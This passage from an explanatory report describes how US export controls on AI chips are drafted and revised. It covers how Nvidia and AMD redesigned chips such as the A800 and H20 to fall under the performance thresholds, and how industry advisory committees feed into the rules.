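# How chipmakers and cloud providers influenced US export controls on AI chips

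## How US chip export rules are made and what the agency needs to know

US export controls on AI chips determine which advanced chips companies may sell abroad, to whom, and with whose permission. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. The current controls began in August 2022 and mainly target China. They apply to Nvidia and AMD, which design the chips, and increasingly to cloud providers such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which buy chips in bulk and rent out the computing power. These companies lobby over the rules, as any regulated industry does, but they also hold much of the technical knowledge the rules depend on, which makes their influence harder to trace than ordinary lobbying.

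An AI chip is a processor that does a very large number of simple multiplications and additions at once. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first developed for drawing images. Training an AI model means running huge amounts of data through it and adjusting billions of numbers inside it. One chip would take far too long, and a large model would not fit in its memory, so developers split the work among thousands of chips. These chips constantly exchange results, and a fast chip spends much of its time waiting if its links to other chips are slow or if it cannot read its own memory quickly enough. A chip's usefulness therefore depends on the speed of those links (interconnect bandwidth) and of its memory (memory bandwidth) as well as its raw computing speed, and a chip that is weak in one respect can still be valuable if it is strong in another.

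*Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler* (2022) gives BIS's reasons for restricting these chips. AI can speed up military planning and logistics, and it has uses in radar, electronic warfare and signals intelligence. China's policy of "military-civil fusion" aims to remove the barriers between civilian and military research, so a sale to a civilian buyer does not guarantee civilian use. Kendler, who ran export administration at BIS, also told companies that the agency had drawn the rule narrowly to limit harm to commerce.

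### The agency, the list and the licence

The same arm of the Commerce Department both promoted and licensed exports until 1985, when the Reagan administration split the two jobs, according to Fergusson, Kerr and Casey (2021) in *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*. But BIS stayed inside Commerce, and its mission still includes economic goals alongside national security.

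The agency's legal power comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which has no expiry date. For most of the 24 years before that, the older statute had lapsed and presidents kept the controls in force by declaring national emergencies. The U.S. Code's *Additional authorities* requires the Secretary of Commerce to keep a list of controlled items "in consultation with" the secretaries of State, Defense and Energy.

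Each entry on the list has a number and a technical description. BIS created the entry for AI chips, 3A090, in October 2022. Many goods are not on the list, and others need a licence only for certain countries. The wording of an entry matters a great deal because a chip that falls outside the description can often ship without a licence, unless BIS has restricted the buyer or use. The controls can also cover chips made in foreign factories. Hull (2023), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, explained that if a factory abroad relies on American design software or manufacturing equipment, BIS can claim authority over its output. Without that power, a company could escape the rules by moving production offshore.

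An export licence is permission for a particular export. BIS announces in advance how it will treat applications. Under a "presumption of denial" the applicant should expect a refusal, while "case by case" leaves the outcome open. Defense, State and Energy can each review an application and have 30 days to recommend an answer. A department that doesn't respond in time is treated as having no objection. If the departments disagree, the dispute goes to the Operating Committee, whose chair is chosen by the Commerce Secretary and makes the decision. A department that disagrees with the decision can appeal to a committee of assistant secretaries, then to the cabinet secretaries, and finally to the president. Fergusson and colleagues put the limit for the whole process at 90 days, although requests for information can pause the count and the president has no deadline.

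This gives the other departments a check on Commerce that is strong on paper but weaker in practice, according to *Export Controls* (2025), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress. BIS kept relevant documents in several systems, and the other departments could not readily access all of them. Officials in those departments sometimes recommended denial just to trigger the dispute process, because BIS then had to share more information. Defense officials also said that BIS had removed conditions the Operating Committee had agreed to from seven licences. BIS acknowledged doing so in five cases and called those conditions redundant or irrelevant.

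The White House sets the policy that BIS turns into rules. The October 2022 controls followed a speech in which the National Security Advisor, Jake Sullivan, called for "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies. Events in November 2026 showed how much this process depends on Commerce's cooperation. *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that President Trump had approved new curbs three times while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick held them up. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then complained publicly about one such delay. Treasury, State and Defense had wanted for months to restrict Megaspeed, a Singapore company accused of moving Nvidia chips into China, but Bessent said Commerce "has the pen" (Catalini and Rugaber, 2026, *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips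 to China*). Megaspeed has said there is no evidence of such exports. Two days after Bessent's complaint, BIS released a rule, and *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) said that Treasury and the National Security Council had written it, so the agency that issues a rule is not always the one that drafts it.

### From draft to revision

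BIS staff normally begin a rule by working out with the other departments what to control. BIS told GAO that its sources on new technologies include public consultation and its technical advisory committees, which have company and government representatives as members. FreightWaves' *Exporters' input 'valuable' to BIS* noted that the officials involved also draw on classified information. BIS can publish a notice asking for views before it proposes a rule, as it did for several emerging technologies from November 2018, but it has usually moved faster on AI chips.

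The quickest tool is an is-informed letter, in which BIS tells one company that it now needs a licence to export a named product or supply a named customer. Nvidia and AMD disclosed such letters in 2022, weeks before BIS issued any public rule. A letter binds only the company that receives it. One questioner at Kendler's October briefing said that computer manufacturers, who build the same chips into servers, had received none. Kendler would not confirm that the letters existed, and the public knew about them only from the two companies.

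BIS more often uses an interim final rule, which takes effect first and collects comments afterwards. Export rules are largely exempt from the usual requirement to take comments first. In 2022 BIS released the text on October 7, the chip limits took effect on October 21, and comments stayed open until December 12, so companies had to comply for more than seven weeks before the comment period closed. BIS had received over 100 questions by the October 13 briefing. One questioner asked for a technical contact to clarify undefined terms, and BIS told them to file a comment or send an e-mail. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) gives the name and telephone number of a technical director and lets companies submit business information confidentially.

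After that BIS answers questions, grants or refuses licences, and eventually amends the rule. A company has something it can do at each stage:

| Stage | What the government does | What a company can do |
|---|---|---|
| Before a draft | Officials decide what to control | Advise through a committee, brief officials, supply data |
| Interagency review | Departments and the White House argue over the text | Lobby whichever of them is most sympathetic |
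| Letter or interim final rule | The requirement takes effect | Disclose it, sell what remains legal, begin a redesign |
| Comment period | BIS collects written views | Propose other limits, ask for exceptions, file confidential data |
| Licensing | Departments review individual sales | Apply, and contest a denial by showing that foreign suppliers offer the same thing |
| Revision | BIS changes the limits | Sell redesigned chips in the meantime |

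Most written comments end up on a public website, but conversations held before a rule is drafted may leave no public record, which makes influence hard to measure. BIS also engaged less with the public and processed licences more slowly in the first year and a half of the second Trump administration, according to law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). This presumably hurts companies that rely on published guidance more than those whose chief executives can phone the Commerce Secretary.

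### The main rules since 2022

In August 2022 BIS sent its letters to Nvidia and AMD. The October 2022 rule turned those private restrictions into a public entry on the control list, with a presumption of denial for most sales to China. In October 2023 BIS tightened the entry to catch chips that Nvidia had modified for Chinese customers, and began to measure chips by total processing performance (a measure of computing power) and performance density (that power divided by the chip's area), according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). The AI diffusion rule of January 2025 would have extended licensing to the whole world, sorted countries into three tiers and capped sales to most of them. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply in full, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule, which it never enforced. In January 2026 BIS moved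 some advanced chips for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review if exporters met security, testing and production criteria. The November 2026 rule formally removed most of the diffusion rule and required licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for US-headquartered companies. It also introduced the first broad licence requirement for chips in foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. It uses the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", the term in earlier rules, because an executive order changed it.

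### Five kinds of fact

To write any of these rules, officials needed facts about chips and the chip market that companies often knew first. A regulated firm has an information advantage when it knows more than the regulator about facts needed to write or enforce a rule. This advantage need not lead to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the interests of the firms it regulates instead of its public purpose.

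In *Kevin Wolf Testimony Before the House Foreign Affairs Oversight and Accountability Subcommittee*, Wolf (2023) called identifying what to control in these technologies "extraordinarily difficult". He had held Kendler's post under President Obama and was by then a law firm partner. For AI chips, identifying what to control requires five kinds of information.

The easiest thing to find out is what an existing chip can do. The designer measures its performance and publishes much of the data because customers want it, and anyone who buys the chip can test it. Companies usually classify their own products against the control list, but they can ask BIS for a ruling. BIS processed 3,700 such requests in 2023, for all kinds of goods. Before a chip goes on sale, the designer has most of the measurements, and the manufacturer and early customers have some.

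It is harder to determine which properties matter for AI, because they change as developers find new ways to train and run models. Model developers, cloud providers and chip designers know the most about this, but university researchers and the Energy Department's national laboratories, which operate supercomputers, also know a good deal. In 2022 BIS chose computing speed and interconnect bandwidth. When asked how the agency defined AI, Kendler said the controls were based on a chip's technical parameters and not on any definition. This makes a rule easier to apply, but its effectiveness depends on choosing the right parameters. The H20, which Nvidia announced for China in November 2023, had fewer processing cores than the H100 it was based on, but Nvidia had optimised it for memory bandwidth and for inference, which is running a model after training.

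Officials also need some idea of what firms could build next. If a limit is based only on today's products, firms can design new ones that fall just below it. To foresee those products, officials would have to know which features a designer can easily reduce, how much performance would be lost, and how long the redesign would take. The companies' engineers know this, and their manufacturers know parts of it. After the October 2022 rule, Nvidia cut the chip-to-chip link speed of two restricted products by a third and offered the modified versions in China, which BIS took a year to restrict.

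BIS also needs to know what foreign rivals can supply. If a Chinese buyer can get an equally good chip elsewhere, the control costs American firms a sale and achieves little. Congress has told the government to consider this "foreign availability" since 1969, and the regulations set a demanding test, requiring the foreign item to be of comparable quality, actually available, and plentiful enough to make the US control ineffective. Hull, who had been acting head of BIS in 2019 and 2020, warned that controls can lose force every day as technology advances and must take foreign supply into account. Fergusson and colleagues quote a complaint from a House hearing as early as 1969 that evidence of availability "is difficult to come by". Rival producers have the best figures on their own output and quality. US sellers learn something from the deals they lose, but a US company reporting a strong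 Chinese competitor often stands to gain if BIS believes it. Intelligence agencies collect their own information, and the CIA director sits, without a vote, on the cabinet-level board that settles licence disputes.

Finally, BIS needs to know where chips end up. The seller knows the first buyer, and distributors, server makers and data-centre operators know the later ones, but a smuggler has reason to hide the last one. BIS carried out 1,509 end-use checks in 2023, but these covered every kind of export it controls, and the Congressional Research Service reports that the agency has had trouble inspecting licensed buyers in China. Much of the checking therefore falls to companies. Many restrictions on buyers and uses apply only when an exporter has "knowledge" of the forbidden destination or use, which in the regulations includes awareness of a high probability. Renting makes use harder to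 track, because a Chinese company can use a chip that stays in Malaysia, and the data-centre operator has the customer records. The November 2026 rule accordingly requires data centres, foreign chip factories and exporters to investigate who owns their customers, including indirect owners. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that operators above a certain size must also work out whether several of their sites are so closely networked that BIS would count them as one.

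## Chips redesigned to fall below the limits

On August 26, 2022, BIS told Nvidia that it needed a licence, effective immediately, to export its A100 and H100 chips to China, Hong Kong or Russia. The A100 was then a standard chip for AI data centres, and Nvidia was still developing its successor, the H100. Nvidia told investors five days later in a notice reproduced in Mejia's *NVIDIA (NVDA) exports to China have new U.S. government-imposed license requirements* (2022). BIS relied on a provision that lets it demand licences when it sees an unacceptable risk of goods reaching a military user. It rarely sends letters imposing such requirements, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Trade Matters* (2022). AMD said it could no longer sell its MI250 chip to China but believed its MI100 was unaffected, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Creates New Supercomputer Chip For Chinese Market*.

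The letter to Nvidia also covered any future Nvidia chip that roughly matched the A100 in both peak performance and the speed at which it exchanged data with other chips. A chip with the A100's computing power but slower links would therefore need no licence, and Nvidia's engineers could start work on one immediately, six weeks before BIS published a rule.

BIS soon had to adjust the restrictions. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Export Rules May Cost Nvidia $400 Million* (2022) reported that after Nvidia's disclosure, the government let the company continue the exports it needed to finish developing the H100, support American A100 customers until March 2023, and handle orders through its Hong Kong facility. Some of the H100's development evidently depended on exports that the letter had blocked, even though Nvidia meant to sell the chip worldwide. Either BIS didn't know this in August or it decided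 to fix the problem later.

### Slower links, same computing power

Under the October 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence if it scored at least 4,800 on a measure of computing power and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The score was the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers used. In the Nvidia slides *A100 Performance*, Hinsche (2020) gave the A100's speed as 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and its link speed as 600 gigabytes per second. Multiplying 312 by 16 gives 4,992, so the A100 was 4% over the first limit and exactly at the second.

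By early November, Chinese server makers were advertising a new Nvidia chip, the A800. Reuters' *Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets US export controls* (2022) compared it with the A100 using a Chinese distributor's website and found that the A800's links ran at 400 gigabytes per second. Analyst Wayne Lam said the A800 looked like a repackaged A100. Its computing score was still 4,992, but the limits didn't cover it because its links were too slow to meet the second condition. Nvidia later made the H800, a version of the H100 with the same computing power but slower links.

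Nvidia had probably prepared the A800 before BIS released its rule on October 7. Nvidia told Reuters that the chip "went into production in Q3", which could mean by the end of September, at least a week before the rule, or by October 30, when Nvidia's own third quarter ended. But the Chinese outlet Caixin reported in late September that Nvidia was considering alternatives for its Chinese customers, according to TechNode's *GPU giant Nvidia offers A800 for Chinese clients* (2022). Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Third Quarter Fiscal 2023 Results* also attributed a decline in revenue to the new restrictions but added that sales of "alternative products into China" had largely made up for it. Some of those sales may have been of other chips, since Nvidia called the A800 "another alternative product", but the quarter ended only 23 days after the rule, which is very little time to prepare, make and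 sell a new product.

Nvidia would not have needed a leak to do so, because it already knew from the August letter which two properties counted and roughly where the limits lay. Nvidia would not say whether it had consulted the Commerce Department about the chip, and the department declined to comment. The motive is clearer, since 26% of Nvidia's revenue in its 2022 financial year had come from China, and the company had warned investors that about $400 million of sales in a single quarter were at risk.

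Lam considered the slower links a clear downgrade for a data centre in which thousands of chips work together. But BIS wrote in its October 2023 rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, that it had learned of chips below the old limits with "nearly comparable AI model training capability". Its sources were open-source reporting, public comments and the intelligence community. The A800's basic specifications were on a distributor's website in November 2022, so BIS did not have to wait for Nvidia to reveal them. It was harder to judge how much a slower link would hold back someone training a large model, which depends partly on how cleverly that person divides the work among the chips.

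### What DeepSeek did with the H800

The best-known evidence on that question comes from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company whose V3 and R1 models surprised many American officials in early 2025. DeepSeek estimated that its final training run on H800s cost $5.576 million, assuming a price of $2 per chip-hour, according to Gregory Allen's written testimony to the House science committee. That works out to about 2.8 million chip-hours. Allen warned against treating the $5.576 million as the cost of the model, because it left out hundreds of earlier experiments and all the computing DeepSeek did after the main run.

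The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a very strong model on chips with deliberately slowed links. The figures don't show how many hours the same run would have taken on H100s, however, so we can't use them to work out how much the slower links held DeepSeek back. *The H20 Problem*, published by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that favours tighter controls, said that DeepSeek had trained V3 and R1 largely on H800s and on a later Nvidia chip, the H20. H800s were on the market for nearly seven months before the government blocked them, which the institute called a failure to act in time. It also quoted DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that the company's problem was never money but the bans on advanced chips. If he is right, the controls constrained DeepSeek even though Nvidia had found a way to keep selling.

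### The new test of October 2023

In October 2023 BIS dropped the limit on link speed, the one Nvidia had designed around, and replaced the whole test. (The document is inconsistent on this point. In one reply to a commenter BIS wrote that it was keeping the link-speed parameter, but the new control text left it out.)

Bill Drexel, an analyst at the think tank CNAS, suggested in *America's commercial sanctions on China could get much worse* that the government might look only at computing power, which would be simpler than finding a "sweet spot" between power and link speed. Officials had been weighing that simplicity against the drawback that a limit low enough to catch the less powerful AI chips would also catch chips for video games. BIS ended up using two measurements and considering the chip's intended market.

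The first measurement, total processing performance (TPP), is close to the old score but has a clearer definition. Commenters had complained that nobody knew exactly what counted as an "operation". BIS now based the count on the multiply-accumulate, the basic step in AI computing, in which a chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. Each such step counts as two operations:

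**TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulates per second × bit length**

A company calculates this for every bit length the chip supports and uses the highest result. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explained that only performance on "dense" matrices counts. Nvidia's slides also list a speed of 624 trillion operations per second for the A100 on matrices containing many zeros that the chip can skip. Using that number would double the chip's TPP.

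The second measurement is performance density:

**Performance density = TPP ÷ chip area in square millimetres**

The area includes all the chip's logic silicon made with modern transistors, which usually means a manufacturing process of 16 nanometres or below. According to CSET, Kendler clarified that the entire logic chip counts, including its built-in caches, but separate stacks of memory packaged beside it do not.

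BIS introduced the density measure to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones. Suppose a company made a chip with a quarter of the H100's area and a quarter of its performance. Its TPP would be about 3,960, below the 4,800 limit, and a buyer could order four instead. But its density would be the same as the H100's, so the new rule would restrict it.

For chips that companies design or market for data centres, the thresholds were as follows:

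| TPP | Performance density | Requirement for sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
| 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 | Notify BIS before export |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 | Notify BIS before export |

For chips in the last two rows, the exporter had to apply to BIS at least 25 days before shipping so that BIS could object. Chips for other markets, such as gaming, were not controlled under this entry if their TPP was below 4,800, and needed only this advance notification if it was above.

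Goujon and Kleinhans (2023), in *All In*, calculated the results for the main chips. The A100 had a TPP of 4,992 and an area of 826 square millimetres, giving a density of 6.04, just above the BIS limit of 5.92. The H100 had a TPP of 15,832 and a density of 19.45, each more than three times its limit. The A800 had the same TPP and density as the A100, so BIS now restricted it as well. In its filing, NVIDIA (2023) listed the A800, the H800, two other data-centre chips and a gaming chip, the RTX 4090, among the affected products.

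Goujon and Kleinhans thought the message to chip designers was "don't even bother" making another high-performance chip for China, because regulators would extend the rules to cover it. AMD had been considering Chinese versions of its MI250 and MI300, but Goujon and Kleinhans judged that the new limits had ended those plans. Nvidia, however, told investors in November that the rules would not have a meaningful effect in the near term because it could sell the same chips elsewhere, Fortune (2023) reported. It also had a new set of chips for China.

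### The H20

On November 9, 23 days after BIS announced the new test, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023) reported that Nvidia already had samples of three more chips for China: the H20, L20 and L2. They reported that mass production would begin within a month. The H20 was the most important of the three.

Nvidia built the H20 from the H100's design and disabled most of the computing power. The H20 can perform about 148 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 148 × 16, or 2,368, which is 15% of the H100's. The H100's TPP and density imply an area of 814 square millimetres. If the H20 has the same area, its density is 2,368 ÷ 814, or about 2.9.

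The limits in the table explain both values. A chip with a TPP of 2,400 or more would fall into the third row unless its density was below 1.6, which would take at least 1,500 square millimetres of silicon, nearly double the H100's area. The TPP therefore effectively had to stay below 2,400. A chip just under that limit could still fall into the fourth row if its density reached 3.2, so it needed an area above about 750 square millimetres. The H100's silicon was large enough. Disabled circuits still counted towards the area, so switching off most of the chip lowered its density as well as its TPP. The H20's TPP was within 1.4% of the highest that Nvidia could have sold freely on silicon of that size.

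| Chip | TPP | Density | Link speed (GB/s) | October 2022 test | October 2023 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.04 | 600 | Licence | Licence |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.04 | 400 | No licence | Licence |
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.45 | 900 | Licence | Licence |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | No licence | No licence |

Since BIS had dropped the limit on link speed, the H20 could have the same link speed as the H100. Neither formula measured memory, so Nvidia could also give the H20 a higher memory bandwidth, about 4 terabytes per second compared with 3.35 for the standard data-centre H100. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD*, Lennart Heim, who researches AI chips, called it "a neat trick" to maximise the one specification that nobody controlled.

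Fast memory matters most for inference, when a finished model answers questions. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read essentially the whole model from memory. An H100 needs about 21 milliseconds to read a 70-gigabyte model, which limits it to about 48 tokens per second for a single user. An H20 has less than a sixth of the H100's computing power, but it reads the same model in 17.5 milliseconds and can reach 57 tokens per second, roughly 20% more.

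Patel and colleagues and the Institute for Progress both put the H20's advantage over the H100 in inference at about 20%, but it doesn't hold for every kind of inference. Computing power is usually the bottleneck when a model reads a long prompt, because the model handles many tokens at once. It can also be the bottleneck when one chip serves many users, because a single pass through memory produces a token for each of them.

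In late 2023 most people still considered inference less important than training. That changed with "reasoning" models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, which write out long chains of thought before answering and so use far more inference. Developers also began to rely on inference during training, to generate practice data and to let models learn from attempting problems. The Institute for Progress claimed that AI researchers and engineers had seen the importance of chips like the H20 almost a year before its April 2025 report. The institute wanted the government to hire a technical team that would notice such changes sooner.

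### Raimondo's warning and Nvidia's answer

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said at a defence forum in December 2023 that if a company redesigned a chip around a particular cut-off so that China could still use it for AI, she would "control it the very next day." Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, replied a few days later that his company was working closely with the government to create products that complied with the rules.

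About a week after the warning, Raimondo sounded much more accommodating. She told an interviewer that Nvidia could and should sell AI chips to China, since most would have commercial uses, and that only the most powerful were off limits. She said Huang had assured her that Nvidia did not want to break the rules and had asked the government to tell the company what they were.

Later that month Nvidia released the RTX 4090D, a gaming chip for China. The original RTX 4090 had a TPP of roughly 5,300, and Nvidia cut about a tenth of its processing cores to get below 4,800, the only limit that applied to gaming chips. This was a much smaller cut than the one Nvidia had made for the H20, because data center chips faced stricter limits. Nvidia said it had engaged extensively with the government while developing the 4090D.

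A company had some influence over which set of limits applied to its chip. According to CSET, BIS and companies' lawyers would consider whether the chip had features specific to data centres, such as a connector for fast links, and how its designer advertised it.

AMD's first attempt was less successful. In March 2024 Bloomberg reported that AMD had designed a weaker AI chip for China and sought the Commerce Department's approval, but that officials considered it still too powerful to sell without a licence. Officials reportedly told AMD that it would have to apply for one, although this is sometimes described as a refusal. AMD did sell another chip designed to fit the limits, the MI308. AMD's experience suggests that officials were prepared to object to some redesigned chips before they went on sale.

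The Biden administration didn't object to the H20, or at least not effectively. In December 2024 BIS barred exports to China of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that makes the H20 good at inference, but left the H20 itself unrestricted. The Senate Banking Committee later complained in a letter that the administration "did not finish the job". Raimondo had said she would control such redesigned chips the "very next day", but the H20 wasn't restricted until 16 months later, after she had left office.

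### Memory and links enter the test

On April 9, 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China. According to NVIDIA (2025), the requirement also covered any other chip achieving the H20's "memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". It applied to exports to other countries under a US arms embargo as well, and to companies based in, or with a parent company in, any of these countries.

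In 2022 a chip needed a licence only if it reached two limits, so Nvidia could avoid the requirement by reducing whichever property its customers valued less. Under the 2025 wording, a chip needed a licence if it matched the H20 in either of two properties. The wording also covered a combination of the two, which made it harder to lower one while raising the other. Computing power was not a criterion, so a chip with a weak processor and excellent memory now needed a licence.

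The government's stated concern was that Chinese buyers would use the chips in a supercomputer, a use BIS had restricted since 2022 regardless of the chip's own TPP. The Institute for Progress made a similar argument at the time. Chinese companies had ordered about 1.3 million H20s, worth more than $16 billion, and the institute calculated that they could not put more than about 2,700 in one installation without crossing the supercomputer threshold. To comply, they would have needed nearly 500 separate data centres, but companies that buy so many chips usually want to connect them. The institute also cited Tencent's reports on its Hunyuan-Large model as a sign that the company had probably already built an H20 cluster above the threshold. It inferred this from the model's size and the likely length of the training run, which Tencent had not disclosed.

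The institute's report came out too late to have prompted the restriction. It was published on the day Nvidia disclosed the requirement, nearly a week after the government had told the company about it, according to Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*.

A company that designs a chip to fall just under a limit is betting that the limit will last. Nvidia expected to lose $5.5 billion on H20 stock and commitments. Tom's Hardware's *AMD takes $800M haircut* (2025) reported that AMD's MI308 also needed a licence and that AMD warned of charges of up to $800 million.

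Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia readies cut-down HGX H20 GPU for China* described Nvidia's plans for a further weakened H20 that would fit the new thresholds, which BIS had not published. In July the government reversed its position on the original H20 and assured Nvidia that it would grant licences, according to S&P Global. BIS later used memory bandwidth in a public rule as well. In January 2026 it opened case-by-case review to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, according to Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China* (2026).

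### How much room the limits leave

In *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions*, Ning and Wentzlaff (2025) studied what a designer could build in principle, rather than what Nvidia chose to build. They worked out which parts of a chip's design the rules on TPP, density and device bandwidth restrict. They then searched a large range of compliant designs for those that ran language models best, and compared them with a baseline chip that the rules restrict.

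The best compliant designs were faster than the restricted chip, gaining 4% in "prefill", when a model reads the prompt, and 27% in "decoding", when it writes the answer one token at a time. The larger gain in decoding is what one would expect from the H20, because the rules limit the computing power that prefill needs but leave designers more freedom with the memory that decoding needs.

These results are for inference on hypothetical chips, so they don't show that anyone could train a large model faster on a compliant design. But they show that the H20 was not a fluke. A rule that measures computing power and chip area leaves a lot of useful performance uncontrolled, and engineers can design compliant chips that provide it.

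Ning and Wentzlaff also tested whether regulators could improve on limits based only on theoretical computing power. Two chips with the same theoretical computing power can perform very differently on a real AI task, and a good metric should keep that spread narrow. Adding limits on specific features of a chip's architecture made the spread up to 42.4 times narrower. They proposed using such limits to define gaming chips too, so that a chip could qualify because its architecture made it bad at AI, regardless of how it was advertised.

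The study is also relevant to who has the necessary knowledge, because academics could explore the range of legal designs without being chipmakers. BIS could have commissioned something similar before it set the 2023 thresholds. But the study appeared in June 2025, more than a year and a half after those thresholds, while Nvidia had samples ready in about three weeks.

### Compliance or defeat of the rule's purpose

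Nobody seriously disputes that the redesigned chips were legal when Nvidia first sold them, and CSET said so about the A800 and H800. Nvidia said that the A800 met "the US Government's clear test" and that no one could reprogram it to exceed the limits. This is a good argument, since a published threshold defines what companies may sell as well as what they may not, and BIS could have chosen a lower one. Raimondo's later remarks suggest that she accepted this, at least for chips well below the top of the range.

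The opposing argument is that Nvidia's compliance with the text of the rule matters little if Chinese developers still got most of what the rule was meant to deny them. BIS had described the density limit as a way to prevent "technical workarounds". In July 2025 the chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) wrote to Lutnick that the H20 was significantly better than anything Chinese chipmakers could produce, particularly in its memory, and that it had directly helped DeepSeek.

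The argument is stronger against the A800 and H800 than against the H20. BIS wanted to limit China's ability to train advanced models, and Nvidia kept all the computing power that made the A100 and H100 good at training. It reduced only the link speed, and BIS itself concluded that the resulting chips were nearly as good. The H20 had about 85% less computing power than the H100, which made it much worse for training, and BIS had written that it was changing the parameters "to ensure ICs for AI training are controlled". BIS had also mentioned the deployment of AI models among its concerns, so the rule's purpose included inference, but BIS hadn't chosen a measurement that captured it. The H20 is therefore better evidence that BIS chose its test badly than that Nvidia defeated the rule.

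Chipmakers will design products just below any fixed limit, and a limit that suits this year's models may not suit next year's. Unpublished limits like those of April 2025 are harder to design around, but companies have to guess what they are, and outsiders can't judge the policy. In August 2025 the House Select Committee on the CCP proposed a rolling technical threshold, possibly with a trigger to keep China's total computing power at or below 10% of America's. To apply such a trigger, BIS would need a reliable count of the AI chips in both countries, and much of that information belongs to the companies that sell and operate them.

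## The technical advisory committees

BIS appoints technical advisory committees to get technical information from companies before it sets a limit. Employees of the regulated firms meet government officials in these committees about four times a year, mostly in private. The Information Systems Technical Advisory Committee (ISTAC) covered chips and computers, including the part of the control list where BIS put the AI chip entry, 3A090, in 2022.

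### Who gets a seat

BIS's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 730*, part of the export regulations, allows any producer of an item that is controlled, or being considered for control, to ask the Commerce Department in writing for a technical advisory committee. The department must agree if a "substantial segment" of the industry wants a committee and the items are hard to evaluate, for instance because of technical questions or uncertainty about foreign supply. A substantial segment can be 30% of US producers, three or more producers who together make 30% of US output by value, or 20% of producers if they make at least 20% of output. A few large companies can therefore meet the test in a concentrated industry.

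The department chooses the industry members from a list of nominees and tries to balance them by company size, location and products. Other members come from interested government agencies. The members elect the chair, but a government employee approves each agenda, attends every meeting and can end it. An industry member can serve for at most four years in a row and loses the seat after missing four consecutive meetings.

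BIS's *Information Systems Technical Advisory Committee Charter*, which took effect in June 2025, allowed up to 60 members. Members had to qualify for a Secret security clearance, and the government paid them no salary or travel costs. BIS put the committee's annual cost at $53,182, including the cost of 0.3 staff years. With every seat filled, that is less than $900 per member, a very low price for specialist advice on technical limits, foreign supply and the wording of regulations.

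Companies pay for the time their employees spend on committee work. BIS told candidates in an April 2023 Federal Register notice to expect about four meetings a year, each lasting one or two days, plus calls between meetings and frequent drafting of recommendations. A company with an export compliance department can spare someone for this more easily than a start-up or a university laboratory can. BIS excluded registered foreign agents and representatives of companies that foreign governments control, but not those of companies with large sales in China.

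The charter also specified that outside members served "in a Representative capacity and not as special government employees". A special government employee is an outside expert who works for the government part-time, owes it independent advice and must follow federal conflict-of-interest rules. A representative speaks for an outside interest. A chipmaker's employee could therefore properly argue for a higher limit because it would help the chipmaker, and BIS would have to allow for that when weighing the advice. Balancing large firms against small ones doesn't remove this bias, because most firms that sell a product would like looser controls on it.

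### A meeting in July 2024

ISTAC's meeting of July 24, 2024 was fairly typical. The Federal Register's *Information Systems Technical Advisory Committee; Notice of Partially Closed Meeting* (2024) appeared 15 days in advance, although BIS's regulations call for 20. The meeting opened with a public session, which people could attend by teleconference or in a limited number of seats in the Commerce building.

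After introductions, the working groups, which divide the control list among themselves and draft changes to it, gave their reports. The public could then comment. The next agenda item was ideas for the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that agree on common lists of goods to control. Each year US companies suggest changes to BIS, which considers whether to propose them to the other governments. This is the committee's regular route for changing the list, but the United States imposed the 2022 AI chip controls on its own.

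The last public item on the agenda was an industry presentation, with no presenter named, on benchmarks for AI and high-performance computing. A benchmark is a standard task used to compare the speed of different machines. Benchmarks are directly relevant to the chip limits because TPP measures only theoretical performance.

BIS then closed the meeting on two legal grounds, one protecting trade secrets and confidential business information and the other covering information that could "significantly frustrate" a planned government action if released early. A Commerce official had already decided in February that ISTAC could discuss "pre-decisional changes" to the control list in private. The public could therefore hear how engineers measure AI chips but not how BIS might use those measurements. The closed part tends to be much longer. The Federal Register notice for ISTAC's April 2025 meeting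 listed ten hours of sessions over two days, about one hour of which was open to the public.

### Which companies took part

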